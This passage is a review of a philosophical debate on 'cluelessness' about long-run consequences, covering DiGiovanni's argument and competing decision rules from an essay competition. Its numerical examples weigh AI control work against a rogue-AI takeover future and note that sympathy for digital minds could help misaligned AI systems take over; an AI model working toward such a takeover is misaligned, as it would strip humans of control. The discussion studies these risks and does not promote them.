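| Rogue AI values become permanent | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent human values become permanent | −0.005 to 0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent human values become permanent | Whatever makes the changes sum to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Anything else (the catch-all) | −0.021 to 0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

Suppose that AI control lowers the probability of the rogue future by 0.02 and raises that of the benevolent future by 0.01, the malevolent future by 0.001 and anything else by 0.009. If the rogue future is worth 0.7, the benevolent one 2, the malevolent one −0.2 and anything else 0, the net effect is −0.014 + 0.02 − 0.0002 = 0.0058, which favours work on AI control.

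If the benevolent future is worth only 0.2 and everything else stays the same, the net effect becomes −0.014 + 0.002 − 0.0002 + 0 = −0.0122. The work still makes a rogue takeover less likely, as intended, but the futures that replace it are worse. DiGiovanni thinks this is possible because both descriptions are coarse. For instance, humans and AI systems might differ in how carefully they reflect on their values or how well they cooperate.

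The net effect of AI control work can change sign even if benevolent humans are sure to be better than rogue AI. The work could make companies complacent and so raise the risk of a takeover. It could also prevent a takeover but make some other disaster more likely, such as a war with new weapons. In one of DiGiovanni's cases, the work lowers the probability of the rogue future by 0.002. The net effect is 0.001 if all of that probability goes to the benevolent future, but about −0.0003 if only a fifth does and the rest goes to the catch-all.

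DiGiovanni says that he made up the exact numbers, and that this is the point, because he knows of no reason to prefer narrower ranges. The example therefore shows how the sign can flip within such ranges, but not that a reasonable person must accept them. Greaves and MacAskill would not accept them, because they don't think any reasonable representor contains even one function on which efforts to reduce AI risk save as little as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they greatly underestimate how such efforts could backfire.

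### How people come to think of hypotheses

DiGiovanni's case for wide ranges depends partly on how people discover new possibilities. For example, a campaigner for the welfare of digital minds might realise that her campaign could win public sympathy for misaligned AI systems and help them take over. This should affect her view of what else she has missed. To work out by how much, she would need to know how likely she was to think of this danger under each possible makeup of the catch-all, the set of possibilities she hasn't thought of.

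Her list of hypotheses is also unlikely to be a fair sample. People who like taking action may think of more reasons for it, and cautious people may think of more ways for it to go wrong. Personal interests, chance conversations and the habits of a community also affect which ideas come up. She could easily correct for a known bias, but DiGiovanni sees plausible biases in both directions and no clear way to tell which is stronger.

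She might try to do without a catch-all by sorting all possible futures with yes-or-no questions, such as whether sentience in AI is easy to detect and whether the public sympathises with AI systems. Ten such questions produce 1,024 categories, and each category still covers futures in which her campaign prevents terrible cruelty and futures in which it weakens human control over dangerous systems. These are good reasons for wide ranges, but they don't determine how wide the ranges should be, so Greaves and MacAskill can accept much of this and still deny that the ranges include zero.

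### Unknown effects might cancel

If nobody knows whether the unknown effects favor one action or the other, perhaps they add nothing to the difference in expected value. MacAskill says this about the effects of changing who is born, and Greaves agrees that those effects pose no problem for comparing actions. Soares applies the same reasoning to surprises that nobody can picture. If there is no reason to think they make an event more or less likely, he leaves its probability unchanged.

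DiGiovanni replies that people have some information about what they are missing. Even if the campaigner for digital minds began by assuming that the unknown considerations balanced out, her discovery gives her some reasons to expect more bad news and others to expect less, and it would be a coincidence if these reasons balanced exactly. A commenter, Robi Rahman, joked that this was great news because people could now correct their estimates accordingly. DiGiovanni answered that the information points in several directions, and that being unsure how to correct an estimate doesn't mean it needs no correction.

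Before making a discovery, someone can expect future corrections to average zero, even though each will change her estimate. DiGiovanni's point is stronger against people who have already made many such discoveries and must now decide what to infer from them.

Dickens defends cancelling with an example of two hidden piles of objects. He has weak reasons to think that the left pile is heavier and weak reasons to think that the right one is, so he expects that, on average, a balance scale would not tip. If the piles' owner then removes a pebble from the left pile, Dickens leans towards thinking that this pile is heavier even without the pebble, because an object drawn at random is more likely to come from the heavier pile.

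A commenter objected that the pebble is much better evidence than any Dickens had before, so it would decide the matter whether or not the earlier reasons cancelled. A fairer test would be a light wind that blows a little dust from one pile to the other. If the earlier reasons cancel exactly, the dust should determine which way to bet. Someone who believes in cancelling can accept this, and with hidden piles it doesn't seem absurd. It is harder to accept that an equally slight consideration should determine which cause a person devotes a career to.

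### Counting only the reasons already found

In *Reasons Without Aggregation* (2026), published for the EA Forum competition, Avril Shakira argues that people can compare actions without adding up all their consequences. For example, a donor with good evidence that a malaria charity prevents child deaths may judge a donation to it better than one to an untested charity, unless somebody finds a similarly strong reason on the other side. Shakira compares this to expecting the sun to rise. Nobody has ruled out every unknown process that might stop it, but physics gives a specific reason to expect it, and nobody has found a specific reason for doubt.

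In a September 2026 clarification, DiGiovanni responds to this kind of argument by claiming that the balance of reasons favours neither option. He does not deny that there are impartial reasons to donate, or claim that the mere possibility of an unknown objection defeats them. He thinks there is positive evidence, including past sign reversals, that people have missed weighty reasons on both sides. Even someone who ignored the possibilities nobody has imagined would still have to consider hypotheses that people know only coarsely, about which they have plenty of ambiguous information.

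The malaria example also supports Shakira's argument less well than the sunrise example does, because Greaves and Mogensen have already identified considerations on the other side, such as the effects of a larger population. Shakira's method gives a clear verdict when all the known reasons favor the same answer, but in disputed cases someone still has to weigh the reasons against each other. Shakira concedes that there may be no clear winner between two approaches to AI safety.

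### Doing research or saving money first

DiGiovanni agrees that altruists could help their future selves by learning more, or by saving money until they can see which strategy is better, but doubts that the expected benefits clearly outweigh the possible harms. Published research on an AI pause might inspire people to push for a worse version, or antagonise staff at AI companies who would otherwise have helped. Someone who saves might lead others to save too and miss an opportunity that won't come again. A commenter on *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* asked why it would be good to give future decision-makers more power, when extra resources could make their mistakes worse.

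These harms sound far-fetched, and DiGiovanni expects people to see them as nitpicks. But he has another argument that applies even if research is harmless and certain to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without research a person will later choose a strategy worth −5 on one function and 10 on another. With research, she will instead choose a strategy worth 1 on both. The new strategy is better than doing nothing, which is worth 0. But it is better than her original strategy on the first function and worse on the second, so the two are incomparable, and doing the research is not better than skipping it.

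Magnus Vinding, who shared second place in the competition, uses a rule that ranks options by degree to recommend research and flexible resources. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, thinks the boundaries of a representor are too fuzzy for the rule to rank options in practice (reply in Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*).

*The Learning Trap* also argues for exploring first. An agent can stay in a familiar area worth 1 per step or enter an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar area is either worth 2 per step or causes a single harm of 50, after which the agent returns to the familiar area. Over 500 steps, exploring has the higher EV if the chance of a good outcome is above about 9%. An agent whose representor runs from 15% to 90% should therefore explore, and it doesn't need to settle on a single probability because the whole range is above that threshold.

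DiGiovanni replies that real altruists don't know how many steps they have. With 100 steps, the threshold is about 34%, which lies inside the agent's range, so exploring and staying put become incomparable. He adds that entering the unfamiliar area in the simulation reveals everything that matters, whereas real experience may reveal some new considerations but not others that would reverse the verdict. The engineer who submitted the essay responds that the two of them disagree about how hard it is to reduce cluelessness, which is an empirical matter, and asks what DiGiovanni could observe tomorrow that would change his mind.

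## Ways to choose when neither option is better overall

In June 2026 DiGiovanni restated his argument as three premises, so that critics could say which one they reject. He also introduced the verb "c-prefer", which means to prefer one action to another because of an impartial altruistic comparison of their possible consequences. For example, a donor may prefer giving to a hospital because she promised to, without c-preferring it.

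The normative premise is that we are justified in c-preferring A to B only if we in some sense "expect" that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up every possible consequence, would give A the higher EV. It isn't enough that A looks good by some rule of thumb. The conceptual premise is that if our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no grounds for expecting A's EV to be higher than, lower than or equal to B's. The empirical premise is that our understanding is this coarse for every pair of actions. DiGiovanni concludes that nobody is justified in c-preferring any action to any other.

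He later explained that "expect" covers any rough weighing of what the idealised self might conclude, so nobody has to know what that self would actually conclude. DiGiovanni says he feels relatively confused about the normative premise and about the part of the conceptual premise that excludes best guesses, and he thinks criticism of these would be most useful.

### Forced choices and money pumps

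Having to choose doesn't give anyone an impartial reason to favour A, just as it doesn't give the player in Soares's game one. Someone who is forced to choose can therefore pick A without having a c-preference for it.

A more technical objection is that anyone who treats options as incomparable can end up worse off after a series of trades. Gustafsson (2022) uses such "money pumps" to defend each axiom of expected utility theory, including completeness, which requires a person to prefer one of two options or be indifferent between them. Suppose a donor considers projects A and B incomparable. She has a grant for A and swaps it for a grant for B. Someone then offers to swap this for the original grant minus a dollar. One dollar is too little to make the projects comparable, so she may accept, leaving her with a dollar less for A than she started with.

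DiGiovanni replies that this argument assumes she must ignore what she gave up earlier when she judges each trade. He finds that assumption far less plausible than his normative premise. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025), which DiGiovanni co-wrote, shows how she can avoid the loss by comparing whole plans at the start. She rejects the plan that ends with A minus a dollar, because keeping A is better. She may either keep A or switch to B and keep that.

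Oddly, two donors who both hold B may therefore have to respond differently to the same offer, because only one used to hold A. Still, the threat of losing a dollar is not evidence about which project does more good.

### A coin flip between two gambles

In *Announcing*, Tremlett and Aldred (2026) offered up to $50,000 in an EA Forum essay competition for an original solution to cluelessness or a critique decisive enough to move the debate. Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni himself judged the 76 entries. According to Aldred and Tremlett, the judges withheld the large prize because no essay had changed their minds significantly, but they gave smaller prizes to three essays.

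The philosopher Elliott Thornley won first place. He imagines someone so clueless about a claim X that her representor includes one probability function on which X is less than 1% likely and another on which it is more than 99% likely. She can choose between saving 100 lives if X is true, saving 100 lives if X is false, and saving one life for sure. The table shows the EV of these options, and of a fair coin flip between the two gambles, on three of her probability functions.

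| Option | X is 0.5% likely | X is 50% likely | X is 99.5% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 100 if X is true | 0.5 | 50 | 99.5 |
| Save 100 if X is false | 99.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Save 1 for sure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flip a coin between the gambles | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Neither gamble is better than the sure life on every function, so the normative premise implies that nobody could be justified in c-preferring either gamble to the sure life. Thornley thinks it would still be wrong to save just one life, since on every function at least one of the gambles is far better. He takes this as evidence against the premise.

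The coin flip example works even against someone who accepts the premise. If p is the probability of X, the flip has an EV of 0.5 × 100p + 0.5 × 100(1 − p) = 50, whatever p is. Thornley then uses two principles. Under Unanimity, if one option has a higher EV on every function in the representor, we can expect our idealised self to rank it higher. Under Justification, that expectation justifies c-preferring the option. Together, the principles imply that we are justified in c-preferring the coin flip to the sure life. Thornley quotes passages in which DiGiovanni seems to accept both.

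If the empirical premise covers randomised actions, the coin flip is a counterexample to it. If it doesn't, the premises can all be true while the conclusion is false. But DiGiovanni's claim concerns the choices people actually face, where nobody knows the payoffs that exactly, so Thornley needs a realistic case.

DiGiovanni looks for an action that is "nowhere-optimal": on every function in the representor, some other action has a higher EV. If the list of actions is finite and the representor has no gaps or missing edges, then by a known theorem some random mixture of actions beats a nowhere-optimal one on every function. We would then be justified in c-preferring that mixture, even if we couldn't identify it.

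Thornley's candidate is donating exactly $5 to the Make-A-Wish Foundation. He reasons that this could be the best available action on some function only if reflection on the evidence we already have would make it better than giving $4.99 or $5.01. That seems to require believing in a threshold at exactly $5, which nobody has reason to do.

DiGiovanni's rule is to avoid nowhere-optimal actions and choose one that is uniquely best on at least one probability function in the representor. No alternative, randomised or not, can beat such an action on every function, so nobody is justified in c-preferring anything else to it. A person can find such an action by writing down the probabilities she would give if forced to and maximising expected value with them.

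Thornley remarked that this brings clueless people almost back to where they began. A commenter objected that someone with a single probability function must use it for every decision, whereas Thornley's rule lets people use a different one each time. Thornley agreed that "almost" may have been an overstatement.

Thornley made a more damaging concession about the $5 donation, accepting that his test with slightly varied actions doesn't rule actions out. A commenter had pointed out that if a cent makes no difference, the three donations are tied, and an action that ties for best is not nowhere-optimal. For instance, saving 50 lives for sure in the original example is never the sole best option, but it ties with both gambles when X is 50% likely, and no mixture beats it on every function.

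He asks whether reflection could ever make the $5 donation even tied for best among all available actions. He thinks it could not, but admits that this is much harder to check. He may well be right, since Mogensen's argument requires only that Make-A-Wish beat bednets on some function, and beating every other use of the money is far more demanding. If so, DiGiovanni's conclusion has an exception, though knowing that some unidentified lottery is better than a small donation gives a donor very little guidance.

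Clifton liked the argument but doubts that being best on one function counts for much. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one function and terrible on another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause. He would not let such weak support override other moral views. He also questions whether anyone must prefer the coin flip, since once the coin lands, the person has a gamble that she does not c-prefer to the sure life. Thornley answers that his rule uses randomised actions only to exclude other actions and never recommends a randomised action. He adds that anyone who rejects the preference for the coin flip has to give up one of his principles.

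### Preferring an option to some degree

Vinding objects to the maximality rule's unanimity requirement. He imagines an action that might spare a group of beings a lifetime of torture. Its expected effect ranges from preventing all the torture to prolonging it by a nanosecond. The rule still permits doing nothing, because the action is very slightly worse on one function. A tiny change in the evidence could mean the action is no longer worse on that function, which would make it strictly better than doing nothing.

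Vinding would let preferences come in degrees instead. His illustrative formula for cases where neither option is better on every function subtracts the midpoint of B's range of EVs from the midpoint of A's, then divides the result by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. If A's range is [−2, 6] and B's is [−3, 3], the midpoints are 2 and 0 and the half-widths are 4 and 3. The degree of preference for A is therefore (2 − 0)/(4 + 3) = 2/7, or about 0.29, where 1 is a full preference for A and −1 is a full preference for B.

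With this formula, doubts about the far future gradually weaken the case for a near-term benefit. Suppose an intervention has a certain benefit of 1 and long-run effects between −10 and 10. Its total value then lies between −9 and 11, so the intervention is better than doing nothing to degree 1/10. If the long-run effects lie between −100 and 100, the degree falls to 1/100 but stays positive.

Vinding defends the midpoint, arguing that it favours neither optimism nor pessimism and minimises the largest possible error. He admits that it is somewhat arbitrary, but thinks the all-or-nothing rule is more so. Outliers are a problem for the midpoint too, because a single extreme function can move it a long way.

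Mogensen thought the criticisms of the maximality rule were important but was unsure how to understand the alternative. The rule answers whether to prefer A, a question that seems to call for a yes or a no. Clifton objects that adding the same background consequences to both options can reverse the formula's ranking. Vinding himself gave an example of this, in which a background prospect Z occurs whichever option is chosen and is worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 on four probability functions.

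| Option | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Function 4 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | [−1, 1] |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | [−2, 0] |
| A with Z | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | [−2, 0] |
| B with Z | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | [−1, 1] |

A is better by 0.5 without Z, and B is better by 0.5 with it, although the difference between the options on each function hasn't changed. Vinding replies that such reversals happen only where the maximality rule gives no ranking, and that background consequences may legitimately affect what we should expect overall. But it is hard to see why something that happens whichever option we choose should decide which one does more good. Clifton would rather explore a rule that takes the midpoint of the differences themselves. That midpoint is zero here with or without Z, though such a rule can rank three options in a cycle.

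Vinding's argument doesn't depend on this formula, and a better graded rule may exist, but DiGiovanni's objection applies to graded rules more generally. When he considers the total consequences of two actions, he sees no reason to think the possible gains extend further than the possible losses, or the reverse. If the lower end of A's range in the first example could just as well be −7 as −2, A's degree of betterness could be about −0.05 instead of 0.29. Vinding answers that the arguments for the most plausible strategies are stronger than those against them, so even vague degrees of betterness can favour these strategies. DiGiovanni doubts this because he expects the strategies' side effects to be large and poorly understood.

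### Leaving out what nobody can weigh

Bracketing starts from a common reaction to Mogensen's two charities, choosing by the effects one can judge and setting the others aside. Kollin and colleagues use a model in which donating to the Against Malaria Foundation is worth 10 to one child and donating to Make-A-Wish is worth 1 to another. A third beneficiary represents the future, which is worth −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't.

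Suppose the chance of running out is 30% after a donation to Make-A-Wish and anywhere from 20% to 80% after a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation. The paper's range starts at 30%, but with that range bednets could never be better for the future, so nobody would be clueless about which donation is better for it. The future is worth 5 after the Make-A-Wish donation and between −70 and 20 after the bednet donation. The totals are 6 for Make-A-Wish and between −60 and 30 for bednets, so the two donations are incomparable.

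Under bottom-up bracketing, the donor considers each beneficiary separately, leaves out any for whom neither option is better, and adds up the rest. Leaving out the future gives 10 for the bednets against 1 for the alternative, so she should choose the bednets. Under top-down bracketing, she looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for which she can compare the options. She favours an option if it is better for at least one of these groups and worse for none. Here the only such group is the two children, so she again chooses the bednets.

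The two methods can disagree. Suppose there are three people, Ann, Ben and Cal, and an event whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Option A gives Ann 1 for certain, and gives 10 to Ben if the event happens and to Cal if it doesn't. Option B gives Ann nothing, and gives 20 to Cal if the event happens and to Ben if it doesn't. A is better for Ann, and neither option is clearly better for Ben or for Cal. Bottom-up bracketing therefore favours A, even though the total is always 11 under A and 20 under B. Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing for this reason.

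*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026), by the essayist who shared second place with Vinding and writes under the pseudonym Impartial Partially, defends choosing A. On this view, altruistic reasons come from individual people, and only Ann has a settled objection to either option. Adding everyone's welfare together first would override her objection for the sake of people who have no settled objection.

Mogensen replied that the verdict depends on how we identify people. If "Twiggy" names whoever would get 20 under B, then A is certain to be worse for Twiggy. Respecting Ann's objection also means giving up 9 units of welfare for certain, which is a large sacrifice for an impartial altruist.

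DiGiovanni had earlier raised a problem about how to group effects. A donor might say she is confident that her donation saves a child and clueless about its other effects. She could equally say she is confident that it raises the risk of extinction, making some wonderful future slightly less likely, and clueless about its other effects. These two ways of dividing the effects favour opposite choices. *Impartial Partially* answers that the natural unit is a whole person, so the donor should combine all the effects on each person's life, near and distant, before asking whether either option is better for that person.

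A commenter, Toby Crisford, tested this answer with an act that brings him a snack but leaves broken glass in the ground, where it will probably injure someone in a century. The act also has large long-term effects that nobody can weigh. If those effects might compensate the injured person, bracketing seems to leave her out and recommend the act for the sake of the snack. Impartial Partially accepts that she might then have no settled objection based on her welfare, but adds that other moral rules forbid leaving the glass. Another commenter, Jim Buhler, asked whether the eater should be left out too, since he presumably doesn't know that the snack improves his life as a whole. If so, bracketing gives no verdict.

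The judges suspect that this happens in most real decisions. DiGiovanni notes that a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and that nobody knows the balance. Many of those people will exist only if the donor makes a particular choice. If not existing counts as a welfare of zero, the donation is better for people who would have happy lives only if it is made, and worse for those who would have them only if it is not. Clifton points out that all these people stay in the calculation, and the total is as unclear as before. Matching each possible person with a counterpart who exists under the other option would leave most comparisons unsettled, so that they drop out, but this fits poorly with a theory based on what each individual has at stake.

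Impartial Partially responds that a good theory should give no verdict when the reasons people supply don't favour either option. DiGiovanni agrees, but points out that the essay had also promised guidance. Clifton thinks that bracketing by regions of space and time, which exist whatever anyone does, might provide more guidance, but he also thinks that such regions have no moral importance of their own.

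### Reasons besides the impartial good

According to DiGiovanni, rules against dishonesty and virtues such as compassion can still guide people who are clueless about total consequences. These values settle some choices more easily than others. For example, honesty rules out deceiving donors, but it doesn't determine whether to fund bednets or AI safety.

People who give weight to several moral views might add up how well each action does on each view. But if impartial altruism cannot compare the actions, the totals may be incomparable too. DiGiovanni suggests bracketing moral views as well as consequences. He reasons that a view that ranks neither action higher gives no grounds for complaint against either, so people can decide by the views that do rank them. Impartial Partially notes that his actual rule works from the top down, so a view that cannot rank the actions by itself may still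 count as part of a larger group of views.

What people should do also depends on which premise they reject. DiGiovanni thinks those who accept bracketing as an impartial justification should arguably favour near-term causes, while those who trust their best guesses about the whole future should take into account as many strange considerations as they can. Someone who accepts his conclusion might still work on AI risk simply because nobody has offered her anything better. He thinks admitting this will make her more open to a better option when one comes along.
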